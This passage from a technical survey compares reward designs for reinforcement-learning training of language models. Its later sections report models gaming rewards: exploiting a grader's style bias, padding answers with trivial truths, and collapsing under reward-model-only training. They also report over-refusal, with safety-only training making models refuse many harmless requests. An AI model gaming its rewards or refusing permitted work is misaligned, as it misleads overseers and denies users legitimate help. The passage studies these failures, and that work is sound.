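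The main experiments used groups of 16 and problems from OpenMathReasoning, a set of over three million mathematics problems. Accuracy was measured on 5,000 held-out problems from the same set. PCL (prompt curriculum learning) is an earlier method that predicts each question's pass rate and picks questions with predicted rates near a target.

| Model | GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks | Fewer steps to match GRPO |
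|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 49% |

The last column shows how much sooner Goldilocks reached GRPO's final accuracy. The comparison is fair on hardware because every method had eight GPUs, and Goldilocks used one of its eight to run the selector, which cut its batch by an eighth. The gain also held across four random seeds with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where GRPO averaged 40.3% (standard deviation 0.6) and Goldilocks averaged 44.5% (standard deviation 0.3).

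PCL did worse than plain GRPO on four of the five models, although it also aims for medium difficulty. On Qwen2.5-7B, it kept the average reward closer to 0.5 than Goldilocks did but produced more uniform groups. A batch of half trivial and half impossible questions averages 0.5 but provides no training signal.

Increasing the group size did not match the gain from choosing better questions. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO scored 40.9% with groups of 8, 41.0% with 16 and 38.4% with 32. Goldilocks scored about four points higher at each size.

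On Polaris, a smaller set of about 50,000 problems, Goldilocks again beat GRPO on all five models, but by as little as 0.3 points on Qwen3-4B. Each question comes up more often in a smaller set, so a method can just use the model's past results on that question. MoPPS, which works this way, scored 38.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 36.0% for Goldilocks.

The experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to seven billion parameters, and they don't compare Goldilocks with DAPO's resampling, the obvious alternative. A question far beyond the model's ability should get a low estimate, so it enters training mainly through random selection, and most attempts at it will fail.

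### Help for prompts that never pass

When every answer in a group fails, training needs information beyond the pass/fail verdicts to learn from that group. Some methods assign negative advantages to the failed answers anyway. This takes little extra compute, but as Ding (2026) notes in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, it can only push the model away from the failures it has produced, not towards a success.

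LSPO instead uses worked solutions to help the model find its first pass. In each training step:

1. The model answers every prompt, and the method picks out the all-fail groups.
2. It attaches a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and trains only the adapter on the worked solutions for those prompts.
3. The model tries the same prompts again with the adapter switched on.
4. Any passing answers replace failed ones in the original groups.
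5. GRPO updates the model itself, without the adapter, and the method then discards the adapter.

The passing answers come from the model with the adapter, so the update corrects for the difference in probability between the two versions. The correction is approximate, and Ding doesn't claim that the resulting gradient is unbiased.

Ding trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 103,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per prompt and five seeds per method. The adapter produced at least one passing answer for 4,680 (43%) of 10,864 groups in which every original answer had failed. Only 5.8% of the new answers passed, but one pass is enough to give a group both passing and failing answers.

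The tests used four sets of competition problems, each with 1, 4, 8 or 16 attempts allowed. LSPO averaged 59.9% across the 16 combinations, and the baseline averaged 56.1%. With a single attempt, LSPO led by 1.3 to 4.7 points on every set, so it did more than make the model's answers more varied. For both methods, these are the best scores reached at any point in training, chosen separately for each combination, and no single version of the model achieved them all.

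The baseline was DAPO with resampling switched off, so the result doesn't show whether LSPO beats resampling. LSPO also used worked solutions, which the baseline did not, and did extra computation in every step. Only about 7% of groups were all-fail, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from restoring their gradient and how much from what the worked solutions taught the adapter. A control with the same amount of computation that used the solutions in some other way would help separate the two.

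Written feedback can play a similar role. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a short description of what went wrong in an all-fail group and how to fix it, then lets it try again. If the new group is mixed, the model is trained on it with GRPO as usual. If every new answer passes, the group is uniform again, so a separate loss compares the new answers with the earlier failures. If every answer still fails after the permitted number of tries, the prompt causes no update.

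They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 4,000 mathematics problems. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, their method averaged 46.3%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO and 42.8% for Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that also uses written criticism. The gain over Critique-GRPO is more informative, since GRPO gets no feedback beyond the pass/fail verdict.

### Different credit for different failures

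In mixed groups, the failures contribute to the update, but GRPO treats them all alike. SEAL tries to distinguish between these failures in tool use, where the system's records show what went wrong at each turn. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the price of a flight between two towns. The model guesses the airport codes, receives a message that no route is available, and tells the user there is no flight. The reward is 0, as it would be for any other mistake.

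SEAL uses fixed rules to label each turn, for example as an unnecessary tool call, a missing call or a wrong final state. It uses these labels in two ways, the first of which is to multiply each answer's advantage by a weight between 0.5 and 2. In the group with two passes out of eight, a failure with weight 2 would get an advantage of −1.15, and one with weight 0.9 would get −0.52. The base weights are highest for mistakes with a clear cause and an obvious repair, so SEAL penalizes those mistakes more rather than giving partial credit for near misses.

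The second use is to add hints to the tool environment during training, such as a reminder to resolve a missing prerequisite before trying again. SEAL removes the hints for the final test.

Hu and colleagues trained three models on 400 tasks from BFCL V3, a benchmark for tool use over several turns, and tested them on 400 others. SEAL beat ordinary GRPO on all three:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | SEAL |
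|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.75% | 9.25% | 14.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.00% | 30.75% | 40.25% |
| ToolACE-2 (8B) | 32.00% | 38.50% | 46.75% |

For the 7B model, they also tested the two parts separately. With fixed hints and equal weights, accuracy was 34.75%. Adding only the diagnostic weights raised it to 35.50%, and adding only the adaptive hints lowered it to 34.50%. Adding both raised it to 40.25%.

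The diagnostic weights alone added just 0.75 points. They can't change an all-fail group, because they multiply a training signal that is zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that adaptive hints first turn some of those groups into mixed ones, where the weights can have an effect. That is plausible, but each result comes from a single training run. With 400 test tasks, sampling error alone is about 2.4 points per score. If the four scores are independent, the extra 5 points from combining the two parts have a standard error of almost 5. The overall gain of 9.5 points over GRPO is much less likely to be chance, and fixed hints account for 4 of those points.

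### Scoring whole models instead of single answers

Derivative-free methods compare slightly changed versions of the whole model instead of answers to one prompt. Malladi and colleagues introduced an early example for large models, MeZO, in 2023. It adds a random change to all the weights, measures the score, subtracts the same change from the original weights, and measures again. It then moves the weights in the better direction, by an amount proportional to the difference between the two scores. MeZO never differentiates the score, so it could train directly on accuracy and on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It needs far less memory than ordinary training, but Qiu and colleagues describe its results as no better than those of competing methods.

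Their own method, the evolution strategy described earlier, uses a population of 30 changed copies instead of one pair. Each copy's noise is generated from a random seed, so the program doesn't have to store 30 models. It adds the noise to the weights one layer at a time, scores the copy, then regenerates the same noise and subtracts it.

A copy tested on one prompt scores either 0 or 1. An average over 200 prompts moves in steps of half a percentage point, so it can show small differences between copies. Suppose a small change to the weights turns 3% of all possible prompts from fail to pass and 2% from pass to fail. On a single prompt, the verdict has a 95% chance of staying the same. On 200 prompts, about ten verdicts change, and the score rises by an average of 1 percentage point, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. With 2,000 prompts, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points,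 so a single comparison usually shows the improvement.

Averaging works only if the noise changes some verdicts. The score is flat if every copy fails every prompt, every copy passes every prompt, or the noise is too small to alter any answer. Averaging also doesn't make a first pass more likely. If each answer passes with probability 0.001, the chance that 6,000 independent answers contain no pass is 0.2%, whether they come from 30 copies answering 200 prompts or from one model answering 750 prompts eight times each.

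Scores can also be nearly equal across copies. If 29 of 30 copies tie and the other solves one more prompt, rescaling the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives that copy 5.4 and the others −0.19. One lucky pass then largely determines the update to the whole model. GRPO has the same weakness within a group, but there a lucky pass reinforces only the answer that passed.

Qiu and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and PPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target value. The table shows accuracy, with GRPO at two group sizes:

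| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 13.9% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 30.9% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
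| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 49.9% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy performed best on every model, using the same settings throughout. GRPO and PPO were tuned separately for each model, although the search was small and both methods were sensitive to their settings.

The smallest Qwen model is the clearest case of lost signal. At a pass rate of 0.1%, even groups of 30 have identical rewards 97% of the time, and GRPO barely improved the model. But lost signal can't explain all the results in the table. Qwen2.5-7B started at 31%, and if its pass rate were similar on every puzzle, only about 5% of groups of eight would have identical rewards at first. The evolution strategy still finished more than 11 points ahead of the best alternative. Qiu and colleagues suggest that exploring in weight space makes training less sensitive to the starting model.

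The result is also surprising given earlier theory. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues in which the work needed to search over weights grows with the square of their number. A population of 30 should then be far too small for models with billions of weights. Earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more copies for much smaller networks.

The computing requirements of the two approaches differ mainly in memory. GRPO has to backpropagate through the model, which requires storing intermediate results, while the evolution strategy only runs the model forwards. But the evolution strategy has to generate a full set of answers from every copy. With 200 prompts per update, 30 copies write 6,000 answers, as many as GRPO with groups of 30 but almost four times as many as GRPO with groups of eight. Qiu and colleagues report that their method still needed fewer samples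 to reach a given accuracy. The variant analysed in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, which uses fewer computing resources, also depends on differences between the copies' scores.

This comparison of accuracy used only one puzzle, with short, easily checked solutions, and models of at most eight billion parameters. The baselines did not include DAPO's resampling or any method for choosing prompts. A much stronger test would use competition mathematics, where answers run to thousands of tokens, give both approaches the same computing budget, and include GRPO with those improvements.

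## Experiments with language models: pass/fail against graded rewards

A graded reward can rank eight failed answers that would all get 0 under a pass/fail reward, so it provides a training signal even before the first pass. The usefulness of that signal depends on the quality of the graded score. Experiments comparing the two kinds of reward have produced conflicting results about which is better, and their graded scores vary widely in quality.

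### Grading within each verdict

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes HERO, a method that combines a verifier with a reward model. The verifier is a program that compares the final answer with a reference. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, is a language model that scores mathematical solutions. On 750 answers to problems whose answers are awkward to check, the best verifier accepted no wrong answers but recognised only 68% of the correct ones. With a cut-off score of 1, the reward model recognised 92% of the correct answers but also accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

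In HERO, the verdict sets a range for the reward and the score sets the position within that range. Let u be an answer's score, rescaled so that among the answers in its group with the same verdict, the lowest has u = 0 and the highest has u = 1. The reward is

- −α + 2αu if the verifier rejects the answer, and
- 1 − α + 2αu if it accepts the answer.

With α = 0.05, failures earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and passes between 0.95 and 1.05, so no failure can outrank a pass.

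In a group of eight answers with two passes and evenly spaced scores, the usual GRPO normalisation gives the passes advantages of 1.61 and 1.84 instead of 1.73 each, and the failures advantages from −0.69 to −0.46 instead of −0.58 each. The reward model therefore makes only small adjustments. If all eight answers fail, however, GRPO divides their small differences in reward by a similarly small standard deviation. The best failure then gets 1.53 and the worst −1.53, whatever the value of α, so the reward model alone determines what the policy learns from such groups.

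Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time, after a short round of supervised training. They tested it on four sets of problems with easily checked answers and two sets where GPT-4o had to compare each answer with the reference. The table shows average accuracy:

| Training problems | Tests | Before | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 48.2% | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
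| Easy to check | Hard to check | 47.1% | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 48.2% | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 47.1% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |

HERO did best in every row, and also when trained on a mixture of both kinds of problem. But some of its advantage comes from better pass/fail verdicts rather than from graded rewards. When a 7-billion-parameter language model replaced the program as the pass/fail judge, accuracy in the second row rose from 57.1% to 62.5%, which is more than half of HERO's lead over the program. Accuracy in the first row did not improve.

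The "hard to check" training problems are also mixed. Tao and colleagues selected problems on which generated solutions had failed the verifier, some because they were correct but in an unusual format and others presumably because they were wrong.

Further tests used the easily checked training problems. HardVerify-Math, one of the two harder test sets, has only 250 problems, so sampling error alone is almost 3 points on each score.

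| Reward | Easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Weighted sum of verdict and score, best of three weights | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| HERO without prompt weights | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |
| HERO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8% | 71.4% |

Confining the score to a range set by the verdict helped, but adding the score to the verdict hardly did. Using a reward model ten times larger made little difference. Grading only the failures, with all passes worth the same, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easily checked tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the harder ones. Tao and colleagues conclude that grading failures matters more than grading passes.

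The prompt weights are larger for prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. As printed, the formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same weight, which GRPO's normalisation would cancel. The weights can have an effect only if the code applies them after normalisation.

Training with the reward model but without the verifier could sharply reduce accuracy. On the hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH500, a standard test set, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero by step 150. On easily checked problems, training with the same reward model stayed stable and accuracy reached about 80%.

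### A gradual length limit

Language-model training has to cap the length of answers, which creates another cut-off. An answer that reaches the cap before stating its result counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound so far. In *DAPO*, the cap is 20,480 tokens and a penalty starts 4,096 tokens earlier. For an answer of L tokens, the penalty is

- 0 if L is at most 16,384,
- −(L − 16,384)/4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480, and
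- −1 beyond that.

The system adds this penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 up to 16,384 tokens, 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 0 at the cap. An answer that runs past the cap without a result earns −2. The reward still drops by 2 at the cap, as it would without the penalty, but it now falls gradually before that point. Even the longest correct answer earns more than any wrong one.

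The size of the penalty relative to the main reward matters. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts the penalty to budgets that vary between tasks. Its success reward is 1 or 0, so it halves the penalty, because at full size a correct answer at the limit would earn 0, the same as a short wrong answer.

The evidence for the gradual penalty is weak. In *DAPO*'s sequence of changes, adding it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%, or about one problem out of 30. An earlier step, excluding truncated answers from the update, raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. As with resampling, these cumulative gains don't show what either change would achieve alone.

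*VL Norm* (2025) found that neither leaving out overlong answers nor applying a gradual length penalty helped a 3-billion-parameter model on the Countdown number puzzle. Leaving out overlong answers led to the longest responses, probably because nothing discouraged length. The gradual penalty led to the shortest, which limited exploration and performance. A length penalty may therefore help with competition mathematics but hurt on a task where the model still needs to learn to search for longer.

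### A pass/fail reward for factual accuracy

In Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the pass/fail reward came out ahead. Their verifier, a 32-billion-parameter language model, reads a whole response alongside documents from the web. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The graded alternative, VeriScore, splits a response into separate claims and gives the share that the documents support. Both rewards trained the same models with GRPO. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

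| Measure | Before | VeriScore | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval, quality of open-ended answers | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average over ten tests of other skills | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The last row includes AlpacaEval, which accounts for much of VeriScore's decline. Scores on reasoning and code changed little under either reward. With Qwen3-4B, the pass/fail reward had a larger advantage on false claims (37.7% against 46.9%) but a smaller one on other skills (58.2 against 57.5).

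A coarse reward can be harder to exploit because most small changes to a response don't affect it. Suppose a response makes ten claims and the documents support eight of them, giving a VeriScore of 0.8. Adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 18/20, or 0.9, without correcting either error, while the pass/fail reward stays at 0 until both are gone. The model trained on VeriScore did drift towards trivially true general statements.

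Under pass/fail scoring, a model can also raise its score by making fewer claims. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a response with 30 claims is free of errors 21% of the time, and one with ten claims 60% of the time. The average share of correct claims is 95% in both cases, so a reward based on that share wouldn't favour the shorter response. Pass/fail training cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the claims removed were false. In a test with a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001), however, the model wrote answers too short to be useful. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this.

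Turning VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a cut-off of 0.5 still reduced the quality of answers, so a pass/fail reward isn't automatically safe. That cut-off is also much more lenient, since it accepts a response with half its claims unsupported. In a closer comparison, the verifier rated responses from 0 to 10 instead of passing or failing them, and the model learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. This is the best evidence in the paper that the shape of the reward matters, because the pass/fail and graded rewards came from the same verifier.

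In the main comparison, the difference in side effects may depend partly on when each run stopped. Chen and colleagues say they stopped training if any skill test fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score is 23% below its starting value. Either the rule did not apply to that run or the score fell sharply between two checks.

### When guessing pays

If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right should guess, because "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation both encourage confident errors in this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and scoring accordingly:

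- a correct answer earns 1,
- "I don't know" earns 0, and
- a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t).

A model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) if it answers. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if p is above t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
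|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. The summary in United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* also gives 3.

Chen and colleagues' reward is the opposite extreme from one with no penalty for wrong answers. A response of "I don't know" earns 1, the same as a correct answer, because it contradicts no document. An uncertain answer can therefore never earn more than abstaining, and only the KL penalty keeps the model answering. With a suitable KL penalty, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of questions in PopQA, a test of obscure facts, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When the model was instructed to answer every question, its accuracy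 was about the same as before training, so training had not erased the model's knowledge.

### Adding a score for stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1, along with its answer. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure for probability forecasts. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

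p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence to state is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn the maximum. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score would cause a similar problem even with the correctness term, because any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn less on average than a deliberately wrong one stated with zero confidence.

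Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. In HotpotQA, they removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The *calibration error* in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

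| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, pass/fail | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, pass/fail | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

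The pass/fail model was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA and had a calibration error of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that gave 100% confidence on every answer would have the same error. Pass/fail training increased calibration error on unfamiliar tasks but reduced it on the training tasks because accuracy rose there.

A developer can also keep the pass/fail reward and train a separate classifier to estimate confidence. On HotpotQA, this reduced the calibration error to 0.07, close to RLCR, but it requires a second large model. RLCR had a larger advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones on the six unfamiliar datasets. Asking the pass/fail model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the gain comes mainly from the reward. The analysis also makes responses longer, with RLCR averaging 249 tokens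 compared with 92 for the pass/fail model.

RLCR marks the model's answer as pass or fail and grades its stated confidence. The graded part of the reward depends only on that confidence and whether the answer passed, so the model can't earn more by writing in an impressive style, as it can when another language model grades its answers.

### Reasoning behind correct answers

A reward based only on the final answer is the same for lucky guesses and sound arguments, but training on it can still favour sound arguments on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that GRPO with large groups does this whenever sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the correct answer.

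For example, suppose 30% of responses use sound reasoning and have a 90% chance of reaching the correct answer, while the rest use flawed reasoning and have a 20% chance. The overall pass rate is 41%, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.20 and each wrong one gets −0.83. The average advantage is about 1.0 for responses with sound reasoning and −0.43 for those with flawed reasoning. But about a third of the correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, and each gets the full 1.20.

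To test this on real models, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version of it trained in *DAPO*. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain of reasoning several times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one, a majority, or all of the verdicts to be favourable, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

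On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model was clearly more likely than the untrained one to produce at least one sound solution, even when both had 1,024 attempts. When only the final answer counted, the untrained model caught up after enough attempts, often through flawed reasoning. The difference was less apparent on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

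Wen and colleagues also repeated the *DAPO* training and tracked the model's reasoning. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO can't correct such flaws on questions where every answer already passes.

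These findings depend on a fallible judge, which may give higher scores to reasoning written in the style of other trained reasoning models. The study also compares models before and after pass/fail training but includes no run with a graded reward for the reasoning itself, so it can't show whether such a reward would remove the remaining flaws or just teach the model to write reasoning that the judge scores highly.

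### Why the results differ

The quality of the graded score probably explains much of the disagreement, although no study varies it in isolation over a wide range. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a very good score. A model draws a box around an object in a picture, and the graded reward is the area where its box overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Greater overlap is exactly what the designers want, so there is little to exploit. When a box needed a score of only 0.5 to count as correct, training with pass/fail cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.75 did as well as training with the graded reward, at about 78%. When the test required a higher score than a pass/fail version's own cut-off, that version did worse than the graded one, and drawing more samples did not help. The pass/fail runs also used a related but different training objective, so the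 reward was not the only difference between the runs.

Word overlap is a poor measure of answer quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose graded reward measured how many words its answer shared with the reference. The reward gave different scores to answers in the same group, but the agent made a great many unnecessary searches and training collapsed. The reward did not depend on how many searches the agent made or whether evidence supported its answer.

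A graded reward can also reinforce mediocre attempts when a failure scores far below them. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), agents run a simulated business in groups of four attempts, and a technical failure counts as a loss of about $65,000. Suppose three attempts each earn a mediocre $5,000 and the fourth fails. The average is −$12,500, so training reinforces the three mediocre attempts. A pass/fail reward with a profit target above $5,000 would give all four attempts the same reward, and therefore no training signal. The paper's comparison also changed how the method calculates advantages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pass/fail reward.

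Task difficulty is another likely cause. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the verifier-only run made no progress on the easily checked tests after training on problems whose answers rarely passed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a model could usually pass by leaving out doubtful claims or admitting ignorance. A plausible inference is that graded rewards help most when passes are rare and mainly add risk when they are common.

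Training for longer could reverse a result. Training with Tao and colleagues' reward model seemed to work at step 50, but it had ruined the policy by step 150. In their main results, the run trained on hard-to-check problems with only the reward model scores 79.6% on MATH500. That score must come from an earlier checkpoint or a different run, since the policy would have scored lower after a collapse like this.

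The choice of tests may also hide side effects. Tao and colleagues tested only mathematics, where answers can be checked with a program or against a reference answer. VeriScore mainly damaged open-ended writing, and their results would not show a similar loss in HERO's model.

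## Experiments with language models: safety classifiers as the reward

A safety classifier measures only whether an answer is harmful, so a model trained on its score alone can earn the maximum by refusing every request. The experiments in this area differ mainly in how they account for usefulness.

### Two prompts in one round of training

Suppose one user asks how to open a neighbour's locked door unnoticed, and another asks how to kill a frozen Python process. The model writes four answers to each. A classifier estimates the probability that each answer is harmful, and answers below 0.5 count as safe. One reward function gives 1 to any safe answer. A second does the same, except that it gives 0 for refusing a harmless request. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages.

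| Request | Answer | Probability of harm | Advantage, safety only | Advantage, refusals of harmless requests fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Full instructions | 0.97 | −1 | −1 |
| Door | Instructions with a warning | 0.81 | −1 | −1 |
| Door | Advice to ask the neighbour | 0.12 | +1 | +1 |
| Door | Refusal | 0.01 | +1 | +1 |
| Python | Correct command | 0.04 | +0.58 | +1 |
| Python | Command with an explanation | 0.09 | +0.58 | +1 |
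| Python | Command that repeats the word "kill" | 0.56 | −1.73 | −1 |
| Python | Refusal | 0.01 | +0.58 | −1 |

With the safety-only reward, the update makes refusals more likely on both prompts. It also makes a correct answer to the programmer much less likely, because the classifier wrongly flagged it. Without that error, all four Python answers would have passed and the prompt would have had no effect on the update. The reward would then not discourage a habit of refusing that the model had learned from harmful prompts.

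If refusals always pass, a policy that refuses every request has an expected reward of 1, the maximum. A policy that answers requests and passes 98% of the time has an expected reward of 0.98. Refusing everything is therefore a degenerate optimum, because it satisfies the evaluation without doing the task. Penalising refusals of harmless requests removes this optimum, but the designer then has to know which requests are harmless.

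### A classifier as the only reward

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a language model with a safety classifier as the reward. Qwen3Guard is a family of classifiers that label text safe, controversial or unsafe. In the safety-only run, the reward was 1 if the 4-billion-parameter classifier labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 if it labelled either one controversial or unsafe.

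The mixed reward used W, a second model's score for helpfulness:

- min(−10, W) for an unsafe response,
- min(−5, W) for a refusal, and
- W for any other response.

A response with W = 2 therefore earns 2 if it is safe and not a refusal, −5 if it is a refusal, and −10 if it is unsafe. Unsafe responses to the same prompt usually all earn −10, but the safe ones still earn different rewards.

Both runs trained Qwen3-4B on prompts from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a collection of direct and disguised harmful requests. The developers removed prompts whose eight trial responses were all safe or all unsafe. The test had 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. To avoid rewarding the model for exploiting Qwen3Guard, they used two other models, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, to judge safety. They also used WildGuard to count refusals.

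| Mode | Training | Safe, Qwen3-235B | Safe, WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard (general requests) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% | 41.7% |
| | Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% | 42.0% |
| | Mixed | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 40.8% |
| With reasoning | None | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% | 55.9% |
| | Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% | 53.1% |
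| | Mixed | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% | 51.2% |

The report does not give separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts. If the rates cover all 2,210 prompts, the safety-only model without reasoning refused about 2,135 of them. Only 2,000 were harmful, so it refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or about 64%. For the safety-only model with reasoning, the minimum is about half of the harmless prompts.

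The model's scores on general requests and science questions changed little, so it was not refusing everything. It had trained only on harmful prompts and seems to have learned to refuse anything that resembled them.

The mixed reward prevented that collapse, but the 5.3% refusal rate doesn't show how often the model refused harmless requests. Any number of the roughly 117 refusals, from none to all, could have been on harmless prompts. The rate does show that the model rarely refused harmful requests. The reward encouraged this by penalising refusals even when the request was harmful, so the model had to respond safely in some other way, such as discussing the topic without giving usable instructions.

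Such answers are harder to judge than refusals. The two judges' ratings nearly matched for the safety-only model, but Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% of the mixed model's responses not safe, while WildGuard rated 1.9% not safe. The mixed run also lost 4.7 points on GPQA in reasoning mode, so the claim that it kept the model's general ability is only partly right. Because the mixed run added a helpfulness score and a refusal penalty together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

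### Pass or fail, with a separate rule for harmless prompts

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three reasoning models with the second reward from the door-and-Python example. An answer to a harmful prompt earns 1 if it is safe. An answer to a harmless prompt earns 1 if it is safe and not a refusal. All other answers earn 0. They trained on 1,500 prompts of each kind, using the DAPO method with groups of 16 answers and no KL penalty.

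Self-ReSET adds practice at recovering from mistakes. A version of Qwen3Guard that labels every token finds the point where the model's reasoning turns unsafe. The system cuts the reasoning off there and stores the beginning. In a later round, the model continues from that point, and the reward still depends only on the final answer. Reusing these beginnings gives the model more attempts at situations in which it recently failed, and discarding old ones keeps the practice close to its current mistakes.

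In the results below, "pass/fail only" means training with the same reward but without the recovery practice. WildJailbreak and Fortress are sets of disguised harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless requests that may look risky.

| Model | Training | Safe on WildJailbreak | Safe on Fortress | Answers given on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
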